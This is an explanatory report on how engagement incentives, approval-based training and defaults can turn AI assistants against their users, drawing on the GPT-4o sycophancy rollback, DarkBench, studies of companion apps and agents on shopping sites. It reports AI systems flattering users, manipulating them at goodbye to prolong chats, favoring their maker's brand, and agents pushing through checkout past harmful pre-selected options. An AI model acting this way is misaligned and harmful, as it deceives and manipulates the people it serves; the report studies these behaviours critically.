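The 28% increase raised hearts from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. The helpfulness score comes from a separate model trained on expert raters' judgments, so its drop doesn't directly measure harm to users. Still, hearts rose while the helpfulness score fell, as one would expect from the Kleinberg model. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

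The heavily weighted version also began saying goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The vendor had chosen hearts because they predict return visits, but training on them produced a chatbot that pushed conversations toward an end. The direction of the error depends on the signal, so training on approval need not lead to longer conversations. Han and colleagues considered the moderate weight a healthy balance and suggested trying retention itself as a signal.

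### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within three days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more serious cases, in which replies validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

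The GPT-4o update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Because several things changed at once, it is not possible to isolate the effect of the ratings from this episode. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

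Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI tested several candidate updates on a small share of users. People preferred one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

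Returning to the late March version did not entirely solve OpenAI's problem, because Altman counted that version among the overly sycophantic updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. We can't tell from those cases how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or which version was responsible. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold.

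That left the company with a dilemma, since some of the people it was trying to protect preferred the old behavior. In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman called for "better use of user signals" in December. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on which of two replies users preferred. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement in science or reasoning.

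When GPT-4o's retirement approached in February 2026, a small group of users begged Altman to keep it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had taken the wish for GPT-4o's warmth into account in later models and let users choose a tone such as "friendly". An owner who picks a warm tone in a settings menu gives better evidence of what they want on reflection than one who gives a thumbs-up after a compliment. But warmth can be sincere without being sycophantic, and an owner can't tell from the label "friendly" how much the assistant will agree with them.

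### Instructions, tools and timing

A vendor can change an assistant's behavior much faster by editing its system prompt than by retraining it. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before a conversation begins, usually out of the user's sight. On the Sunday night after the GPT-4o release, OpenAI edited the system prompt and, by its own account, quickly reduced much of the harm. Withdrawing the model took about another day. OpenAI made this edit to protect users, but a vendor could also use the system prompt to tell an assistant to mention a sale or keep a conversation going. Businesses that build products on a vendor's model, often called operators, can write such instructions too.

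A vendor's choice of tools and partners can influence an owner even if the model is perfectly loyal. If the owner asks for the best running shoes under $100 and the vendor has connected the assistant to two retailers, the assistant can compare every shoe they sell, honestly recommend the best one, and still miss a better pair at a third retailer it can't search. Nothing in the conversation would look like persuasion. This matters more as assistants such as Muse make purchases as well as give advice. A vendor may have good reasons to limit partners, such as security or reliable deliveries, so a short list alone isn't evidence of bad faith.

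A vendor also decides how often an assistant stops to ask. In October 2026, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a more capable model for its assistant. According to MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company had trained the model to try other approaches when it hits an obstacle, "instead of stalling and then checking back in with the user". Most owners would want that when a web form fails to load, but they might not when the hotel they chose is full and the assistant starts looking for another. A reward for finishing tasks would favor pressing on in both cases.

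An ambient assistant's notification policy may be the most important way that maximizing engagement works against its owner. In the Kleinberg model, a person's main protection is that system 2 decides whether to start a session. According to the paper, this protection disappears when content reaches people who did not go looking for it, as when a friend shares a video in another app. An assistant that speaks first creates the same situation many times a day. The owner might have foreseen a two-hour conversation and left the phone alone, but a message about the trip they have been planning takes that decision away, and they may respond on impulse.

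A vendor could score each notification by whether the owner replies, whether it leads to a purchase, or whether the owner is later glad to have received it. Replies are the easiest to count. Meta says that Muse "proactively" helps people meet their goals, which is compatible with any of the three measures. A system trained on replies would learn that the owner answers messages about travel late in the evening. It could then send more of them at that hour and keep the owner awake, even if nobody at the company had decided that it should.

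### Do subscriptions solve the problem?

A vendor that charges a flat monthly fee has no reason to want long conversations, so we might expect subscriptions to reward satisfaction rather than minutes. Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't include prices, but adding one supports part of this argument. In the earlier example, a session with no moreishness gives the owner a net value of 10 from five messages, while a highly moreish one gives a net value of 1 from fourteen. A subscription vendor could charge up to 10 for the first and only 1 for the second, and the first would also cost less to provide. If the vendor could observe these values, it would have good reason to build the shorter session.

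The argument works best where both sides can judge the result. An owner knows whether a refund arrived, and will probably think better of an assistant that got it. The GPT-4o episode also supports the argument, since users complained loudly and OpenAI acted within days. A company that sold only advertising might have been slower to withdraw an update that brought people back more often.

But even with a subscription, a vendor usually can't see value directly. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a "smart" pantry that observes what its owner eats and restocks itself. It is sold like any other appliance, so there are no advertisers to please. If the owner finishes a bag of chips whenever there is one in the house, a pantry that assumed its owner wants whatever they eat would keep buying chips. Changing who pays would not correct this mistake, because it comes from how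 the pantry interprets behavior.

Subscription companies often choose return visits as a substitute measure. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In the Kleinberg model, system 2 decides whether to return, so return visits are better evidence of value than session length. But HH did well on daily return, and OpenAI still withdrew it within days of release. People may return out of habit, loneliness or a liking for praise, and an assistant that sends notifications can cause some of the return visits its vendor uses to judge it.

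OpenAI was selling subscriptions throughout this period, and advertising was still among the projects that Altman's December memo proposed to delay. So a company can drift toward flattery even without advertisers. Competition may increase the pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that the company had missed several monthly sales targets and was struggling with subscriber losses. A company in that position could respond by making its assistant more useful, but it could also make the assistant harder to give up.

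Payment is a weak sign of satisfaction too. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes New York Times reporting on a woman who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. By the end of March 2025 she was barely using the service, but she kept paying $200 a month. One case can't show how common this is, but people also keep paying for gym memberships they have forgotten to cancel.

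Few vendors depend on subscriptions alone. Muse Wonder is available only on Muse's paid plans, which MediaPost presents as part of Meta's search for income beyond advertising. Owners on the free tier pay no fee they could withhold, so the vendor must cover the cost of serving them, persuade them to upgrade or find another way to earn from them. If the vendor uses the same training and notification rules for everyone, paying owners may also get an assistant tuned partly on what keeps free users coming back.

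## What has dark-pattern research found, on screens and in conversation?

Websites have sold subscriptions and competed for attention for much longer than AI assistants have, so we have a longer record of what companies do there when their interests conflict with their customers'. A dark pattern is a design that benefits its maker by leading people into choices they would not otherwise make. Researchers first studied dark patterns on screens, and have since looked for them in chatbots, companion apps and the websites that AI agents visit for users.

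### Five strategies

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things". He collected examples in an online "Hall of Shame". One of his types is the "roach motel", which is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. Others include "sneak into basket", where a shop adds an item the customer never chose, and "forced continuity", where a free trial turns into a paid plan without warning.

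Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) gathered 118 examples for *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and news outlets. Brignull's types overlapped, and they mixed kinds of content, such as advertising, with tactics. The researchers therefore proposed five broader strategies. The examples in this table are invented.

| Strategy | On a screen | From an assistant |
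|---|---|---|
| Nagging: interrupting persistently | A pop-up that returns whenever the app opens | A daily suggestion to upgrade to the paid plan |
| Obstruction: making a task harder than it needs to be | A cancellation page buried under four menus | Three rounds of questions before it cancels a subscription |
| Sneaking: hiding or delaying relevant information | A delivery fee that appears at the last step | A recommendation that leaves out the seller's commission |
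| Interface interference: giving one option undue prominence | A bright "accept" button beside a pale "decline" | A paragraph about one hotel and half a line about the rest |
| Forced action: demanding something extra in return for access | A compulsory account to read one article | A refusal to set a reminder until the owner connects their email |

### How common they are, and how well they work

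For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that found product pages, put items in the cart and went to the checkout, covering about 53,000 pages on 11,000 popular shopping sites. Software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sites covered. The true share must be higher, because the program read only text and would have missed a pale "decline" button. More popular sites were more likely to use dark patterns.

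The researchers identified 234 of these patterns, on 183 sites, as deceptive. One example is a "limited-time" discount that restarts whenever the customer refreshes the page. Twenty-two other companies supplied shops with ready-made patterns, and two of those companies openly advertised features that made deceptive messages possible.

Mathur and colleagues didn't count a design as a dark pattern if it encouraged people to buy without subverting their decision. Extra product photos and the option to return a purchase are examples. By the same standard, an assistant's recommendation isn't a dark pattern just because it ends in a sale.

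A count of dark patterns can't show whether they work. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested that with what looked like a survey about privacy. According to Brignull's book Deceptive Patterns, the privacy questions were decoys, and the real experiment came near the end, when participants received an offer of a data protection and identity theft plan. Some saw a neutral version of the offer, while others saw a version with mild or aggressive dark patterns. They believed that their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterward. Strahilevitz (2022) gives these results in slides for California's privacy regulator:

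| Version of the offer | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version sold the most plans, but it also made some people quit the survey. Reviewing this research in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note that the aggressive version provoked a backlash, while the mild version often went unnoticed and worked best on people with less education. The mild version may be the better choice for a company that wants to keep its customers, because it more than doubled sales without a backlash.

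Small obstacles can also affect choices more than visual design does. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie notices they saw during ordinary browsing. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind one more click raised consent the most, and purely visual tricks had smaller effects. These preliminary results suggest that an assistant could strongly influence its owner's choices just by making the owner ask for the alternatives.

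### What changes in a conversation

A shop shows the same countdown timer to thousands of people, and anyone can take a screenshot and refresh the page to check whether the deadline was real. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Watchdog* that a chatbot can produce a dark pattern in response to what a particular person has just said. The method that Mathur's team used would not work here, because it relied on finding similar wording repeatedly, and no two of an assistant's messages might match. It could tell one owner that a hotel is filling up fast and another that they deserve a treat.

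Dark patterns in conversation also come mixed with real help. In one scenario that Shi and colleagues wrote, a user asks what color of light is best before bed. The assistant correctly recommends warm colors, then adds a list of night lights with prices. Some users would be glad of the list. Someone who wanted to avoid the sales pitch would have to read every reply with suspicion, including the good ones, which would make the assistant much less useful.

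Intent is also harder to establish. Brignull's definition assumes that somebody crafted the trick, as somebody must have written the code for a countdown timer that resets. But nobody at Meta set out to make a chatbot that said goodbye for no reason, and training on heart emojis produced one. Shi and colleagues therefore count manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent". This seems right for judging the effect on an owner, who loses the same amount of time either way. But a definition this broad can also include ordinary faults. A long-winded answer could be a way to prolong the conversation or just bad writing.

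Shi and colleagues identified 11 types of conversational dark pattern from earlier research and 482 reported chatbot incidents. Some closely resemble patterns on screens. For example, undisclosed favoritism toward a brand is a form of sneaking, and padding a conversation with needless questions is a form of obstruction. Others, such as simulated romance and constant agreement, depend on the software talking like a person. One type, the use of undisclosed training material, concerns copyright more than steering users.

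### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how readily language models produce dark patterns. They described six categories, wrote sample prompts for each, had language models generate more, and then checked and reworded the results. They gave each of the 660 final prompts once to each of 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier.

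Three language models graded the 9,240 replies because there were too many for people to read easily. In the paper's main results, which match GPT-4o's grades, the average rate of dark patterns across the six categories was 48%. The other two graders found fewer.

| Category | What counted | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while rephrasing or summarizing it | 79% | 66% | 49% |
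| User retention | Trying to build a friendship with the user | 77% | 73% | 49% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% | 50% | 56% |
| Anthropomorphization | Claiming or implying that it is a person | 35% | 40% | 18% |
| Brand bias | Favoring its maker's products | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Sycophancy | Being untruthful to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| Average | | 48% | 43% | 32% |

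Three people also labeled 1,680 of the replies. The researchers compared their labels with the graders' using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was close for harmful content, at 0.90 to 0.98, but only moderate for brand bias, at 0.44 to 0.49. Brand bias, the category nearest to a vendor's commercial interests, was thus among the hardest to grade. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. All three graders gave the four Claude models the lowest averages, although one of the graders was a Claude model.

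The researchers wrote the prompts to draw out dark patterns, so the 48% figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations contain one. In a typical user-retention prompt, someone who feels isolated asks the chatbot to keep them company. A warm reply could count as a dark pattern, though the person might be grateful for it on reflection. Several categories also have little to do with a vendor's profit. When a model softens "Electric cars are impractical" while rephrasing it, the user gets a worse paraphrase, with no obvious benefit to the vendor. Brand bias serves the vendor more clearly. When asked about the best available chatbot, Meta's Llama 3 70B highlighted Llama.

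The low sycophancy rate offers limited reassurance because DarkBench's prompts mostly invite a model to endorse pseudoscience or a controversial opinion, such as the idea that the Earth is flat. A model could reject such claims and still fail the way the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew did, by praising bad ideas and encouraging people to act on impulse.

DarkBench also grades a single reply from a model with no memory of the user and without the private instructions a vendor would add, so it can't detect an assistant that mentions its maker's store once a week for a year. Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) widened the test in *DarkBench+* to ten categories, 2,088 samples in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 models. They report significant risks of manipulation in the "transparency displays" of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. This matters because an owner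 might read a model's account of its reasoning to check its advice. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, another recent test, ImpactBench, simulates conversations of several turns and is meant to assess the outcome for the person.

### "Before you go"

DarkBench measures what models say. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) also examines how people respond. It looks at what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Between 11% and 23% of the real conversations studied contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. An app can therefore often tell when somebody is about to leave.

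The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each response to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative responses.

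De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit the moment when users say goodbye. Their test shows that the messages are common but doesn't show why. A company might have instructed its model to send them, or trained the model on session length. Some of these apps also host characters that users created, and a character in a melodrama may be clingy because its creator wanted it to be. Whatever the cause, Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave.

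To test whether the messages work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion app for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
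|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | n/a | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

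Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one did. The most effective reply hinted that the companion had something else to say. Neither that hint nor the protest that the user was leaving already made people significantly more inclined to quit the app, but the other three replies did. As with the identity theft plan, the milder tactic may suit a company best, because customers won't punish it for a tactic they don't mind.

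Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not expected enjoyment, and it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. This resembles the Kleinberg model, in which a person can keep going without getting anything they value.

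The effects were small in absolute terms. Even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had no pressing reason to leave. The experiments don't show what happens to someone who hears such lines every night for months.

The same words can also be helpful. If an owner says good night and the assistant replies, "Before you go, your morning train has been canceled," most people would want to know. A rule against speaking after a goodbye would block that message too. A better test is whether the assistant really has something to tell the owner, and whether the message could wait until morning.

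### What people notice, and what they accept

In principle, owners could protect themselves by recognizing dark patterns and ignoring them. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about recognizing these patterns. Each person read 11 scenarios, each with a neutral reply and one containing a dark pattern, and said whether either reply felt manipulative.

Recognition depended heavily on the type of dark pattern. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed the list of night lights, and the same number objected to a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old. Only 19 noticed padding, and only 17 noticed excessive flattery. Participants tended to see friendliness and long answers as normal for a chatbot, and some paid little attention to the rest of a reply once they had found what they needed. Padding and flattery are also the patterns an assistant could use every day without causing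 complaints.

Participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they recognized the pattern. Only one of the 31 people who noticed the product list preferred it, compared with about a third of those who recognized the flattery. If someone knows a compliment is inflated and enjoys it anyway, it is hard to call the flattery a violation of their reflective preferences. These totals should be treated with some caution, because the paper also reports that people recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which would give roughly 255 cases. The interviewers explained each pattern to anyone who had missed it, which may account for the difference.

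One participant's change of mind shows how much approval of a reply can depend on seeing an alternative. In the scenario she judged, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the assistant praises their courage. She found the reply heartwarming until she compared it with a neutral one that recommended talking to a doctor, and then she felt deceived. Outside a study, an owner sees only the assistant's actual reply and has no neutral one to compare it with.

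These interviews recorded what people said about written examples. Poonsiriwong and colleagues watched 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation, with dark patterns scripted into both conversations. Eighty percent never flagged one. People who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. The study had no group that received the same advice without the patterns, so this figure doesn't measure their effect. Noticing the patterns and resisting them seemed to be separate. Participants flagged the chatbot's humanlike claims most often, at 14%, and still followed 73% of the associated advice. One type of warning reduced how often people followed the advice without helping them spot the patterns.

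### When an agent meets a dark pattern

An assistant that shops for its owner will run into the tricks that Brignull and Mathur described. These tricks come from the website, and the assistant's vendor may have done nothing wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns, and gave six AI agents ordinary tasks to complete on them.

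All six agents avoided the emotional tricks, which relied on shame, urgency, scarcity and other people's choices, but they rarely showed any sign of recognizing them as tricks. GPT-4o explained one successful choice as "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". An agent that chooses this way could protect an owner who tends to panic at a countdown timer, but it might not if the site listed a bad deal first.

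The agents did much worse when protecting the user required an extra step. All four of the general-purpose models connected to a browser left a harmful pre-selected option in place. Two of them detected the ticked box, which shared the user's information, but left it because it was already ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected an extra item in the cart and still went on to the checkout. The researchers attribute these failures to the agents prioritizing finishing the task over everything else, which a vendor would also encourage by rewarding finished tasks.

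The other two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were products built to operate computers. They stopped at the pre-selected option and asked the user what to do, because their developers had trained or instructed them to check before sensitive actions. All six agents are now old, and newer ones may recognize more tricks. But the result gives vendors a reason to keep these pauses where consent or payment is involved, even as they train assistants to check in less often.

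Asking the user helps only if the user makes a better decision. Tang and colleagues had 22 people do half the tasks alone and supervise Operator on the other half by watching a recording they could pause or reject.

| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pre-selected option | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% |
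| Unnecessary demand for personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Account registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervision improved the results for ten of the 16 patterns, made no difference for four and worsened them for two. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Part of the improvement came from people abandoning a task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the pattern even though the task was left unfinished.

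Supervisors also noticed less of the page. They watched the item Operator had picked and overlooked the others, including some with manipulative labels. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. These supervisors could see the whole shopping session on a screen, which the owner of an ambient assistant usually can't.

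## How much do defaults decide when the assistant makes the first choice?

When an assistant proposes a single pair of headphones, that pair gains an advantage over every pair the owner hasn't seen. Researchers have measured similar advantages in pension plans, organ donor registers and search engines. They call this the default effect, people's tendency to keep the option that applies if they do nothing.

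The default effect has three usual causes, which *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls ease, endorsement and endowment. Keeping the default is easier because changing an option takes time and thought, so people put it off. Endorsement means people assume that whoever set the default had a good reason. Endowment means they treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, as it did for the sellers in the mug experiment. Endorsement probably matters most for an assistant's suggestions, because the owner has asked for a recommendation and the default is the answer.

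### Pensions and organ donors

Some of the best evidence comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, its employees had to sign up for a 401(k), a tax-favored retirement account. After that, the company enrolled new hires unless they declined. It put 3% of their pay into the account and invested it all in a money market fund, a cautious choice with low returns. The contribution limits, the range of funds and the employer's matching payments stayed the same.

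In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) found that among employees with 3 to 15 months of service, 37% participated in the company's retirement plan when they had to sign up and 86% did when they had to decline. Of the employees the company enrolled automatically, 61% kept both the default 3% contribution rate and the default money market fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier hires had. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company.

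The same default helped some employees and held others back. Many who would have saved nothing began to save. But 65% of the new hires contributed exactly 3%, about 12 percentage points more than Madrian and Shea would expect if the default had affected only people who would otherwise have stayed out. Those extra employees would apparently have picked a different rate, and most earlier participants had picked 6% or more. After an employee's first year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar saved, up to 6% of pay, so anyone who stayed at 3% collected only half of the available match. Low earners kept the default most often, with 74% of employees paid less than $20,000 a year doing so, compared with 30% of those paid $70,000 to $79,000.

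The other famous example is organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein report an online experiment in which 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, which suggests that most were willing and that the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing. In Europe, consent rates ran from 4% to 28% in four opt-in countries and from 86% to almost 100% in seven opt-out countries.

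A name on a register doesn't guarantee a transplant, however. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many, and recommended investment in the hospitals and staff who carry out transplants. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations from deceased donors rose by 7%, which could be chance, and the number of living donors fell by 29%. In follow-up studies, people were less willing to donate while alive under an opt-out system because they thought it already supplied enough organs. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic, so the size of the fall is uncertain. A vendor could make a similar mistake by treating the number of owners who leave a setting on as a measure of how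 well it serves them.

### The dispute over the averages

Jachimowicz and his co-authors pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where people had two options. The results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default lowered uptake. Effects were larger in consumer choices and where the default implied a recommendation or felt like the status quo.

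Averages like these can mislead if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. In 2022, this problem led to a dispute about nudges, a broader group of interventions that includes defaults, reminders and simplified forms. Mertens and co-authors had pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for missing studies and put the average at 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

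These corrections weaken the evidence for nudges in general much more than the evidence for defaults. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their conclusion. In the analysis by Maier and colleagues, the estimated effect of nudges that change the structure of a decision, as defaults do, fell from 0.58 to 0.12. Plausible values ranged from 0 to 0.43, so it is unclear from the data whether these nudges work on average.

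Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a symmetric spread around zero implies many unpublished negative results. The data would fit equally well if most nudges had small effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. Even in the corrected models, effects in the intended direction average between 0.26 and 0.44. This is a good reason to distrust any single average, but designers can't use an average that leaves out the failures to judge how likely a new nudge is to work.

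DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided selective publication by obtaining every trial run by two teams that test nudges for American governments. In 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. In the published version of the paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. They excluded default changes from the comparison because only one government trial included any, and they note that defaults tend to have larger effects. Most of their trials tested letters and emails with reminders or plainer wording, so the results are a better guide to an assistant's notifications than to its defaults, although an assistant can send far more messages than a city government.

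The 27-point average probably overestimates the effect of a new default, because published effects often shrink. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had inflated it, but they advise caution about their own test because the results varied so much. The pension result is a gap of 49 points between similar employees of one company, so it doesn't depend on an average across studies.

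How long people take to decide also matters. *The Limits of Defaults*, by White et al. (2021), reports four experiments in which defaults had a greater advantage when people decided quickly. The advantage was trivial or absent when they took longer. An owner who approves a purchase by fingerprint while crossing the street decides quickly. The pension savers had months, but many of them may never have sat down to decide.

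### Search engines

Search engines are a closer precedent for assistants, because people use them every day and can switch for free. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices, according to a figure from the American government's antitrust case against it. In August 2024, a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly by paying companies such as Apple for that position, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The payments show that Google values being the default, but not how many people would rather use another search engine. Google contends that it is popular because its search engine is better.

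*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of defaults on 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom mostly used Google. The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Bing. Taken alone, this result suggests that Google's default status made almost no difference.

They offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. After the two days, nobody reminded them to switch back or paid them to stay. Of those who had accepted, 66% were using Bing a week after the change and 46% after two months. Among those who stayed, 38% said they did so because they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

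So a default can keep people from what they prefer or introduce them to something they like. Some people spent two months with a search engine they didn't prefer, although changing it would have taken about a minute, while others discovered that they liked one they would never have picked. The researchers also paid a third group to use Bing for two weeks and then asked them to choose again. One-third of those who had switched kept Bing, and most of them said it was better than they had expected. Google's default seems to protect its position mainly by keeping people from trying the alternative. An assistant that always proposes products from the same retailer could have a similar effect, because its owner would never learn what other retailers sell.

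To test the effect of lower quality, the experiment also used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's results for some participants. They rated Bing lower, but the researchers could not detect a drop in its use. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a drop of up to nine percentage points. Still, the result suggests that an assistant's recommendations could get somewhat worse before many owners stopped using it.

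Allcott and colleagues use a model fitted to these results to estimate that a choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points but leave consumers each $73 a year worse off, because many strongly prefer Google. If Bing were the default at first and a choice screen appeared later, its share would rise by 15 points and consumers would be almost no worse off. By the same reasoning, an assistant would learn more about its owner's wishes by asking about a setting after a few weeks of use than on the first day.

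The participants were more educated and better paid than American adults in general, and all used desktop browsers. Switching may be harder on a phone, where many owners will use their assistants.

### Three kinds of default in an assistant

The word "default" covers three different things in an assistant, and the older studies apply to some of them better than others.

| Kind of default | Example | Result if the owner does nothing |
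|---|---|---|
| Setting | Memory and late-night notifications are on from the start | The setting stays on |
| First proposal | The assistant suggests one pair of headphones | No purchase |
| Action unless the owner objects | The assistant will reorder coffee on Friday unless the owner cancels | The order goes through |

The pension and search results apply best to settings. With pensions, search engines and settings, somebody else makes the first choice, it lasts for months, and people who mean to revisit it may not get around to it. One such default is Muse's rule that Meta may train on owners' conversations unless they opt out. An assistant does make settings easier to change, since an owner can just ask instead of searching through menus. But that might help less than it seems to, because it does nothing for owners who never think about changing a setting. Allcott and colleagues estimate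 that the effort of switching search engines is negligible, but that 34% of users persistently pay no attention to the choice.

A first proposal is a default only in a looser sense, because an owner who ignores the suggested headphones doesn't get any. Inertia therefore works against the sale, and the pension figures don't apply directly. But once the owner wants headphones, approving the suggested pair is the easiest way to get them. Seeing other pairs takes another request, which could put many owners off, as one extra click did in the cookie-notice experiment. The implied recommendation is also stronger than in the pension plan, because an assistant presents its choice as advice. The employees Madrian and Shea studied took a default as advice even though the company had merely needed to put the money somewhere.

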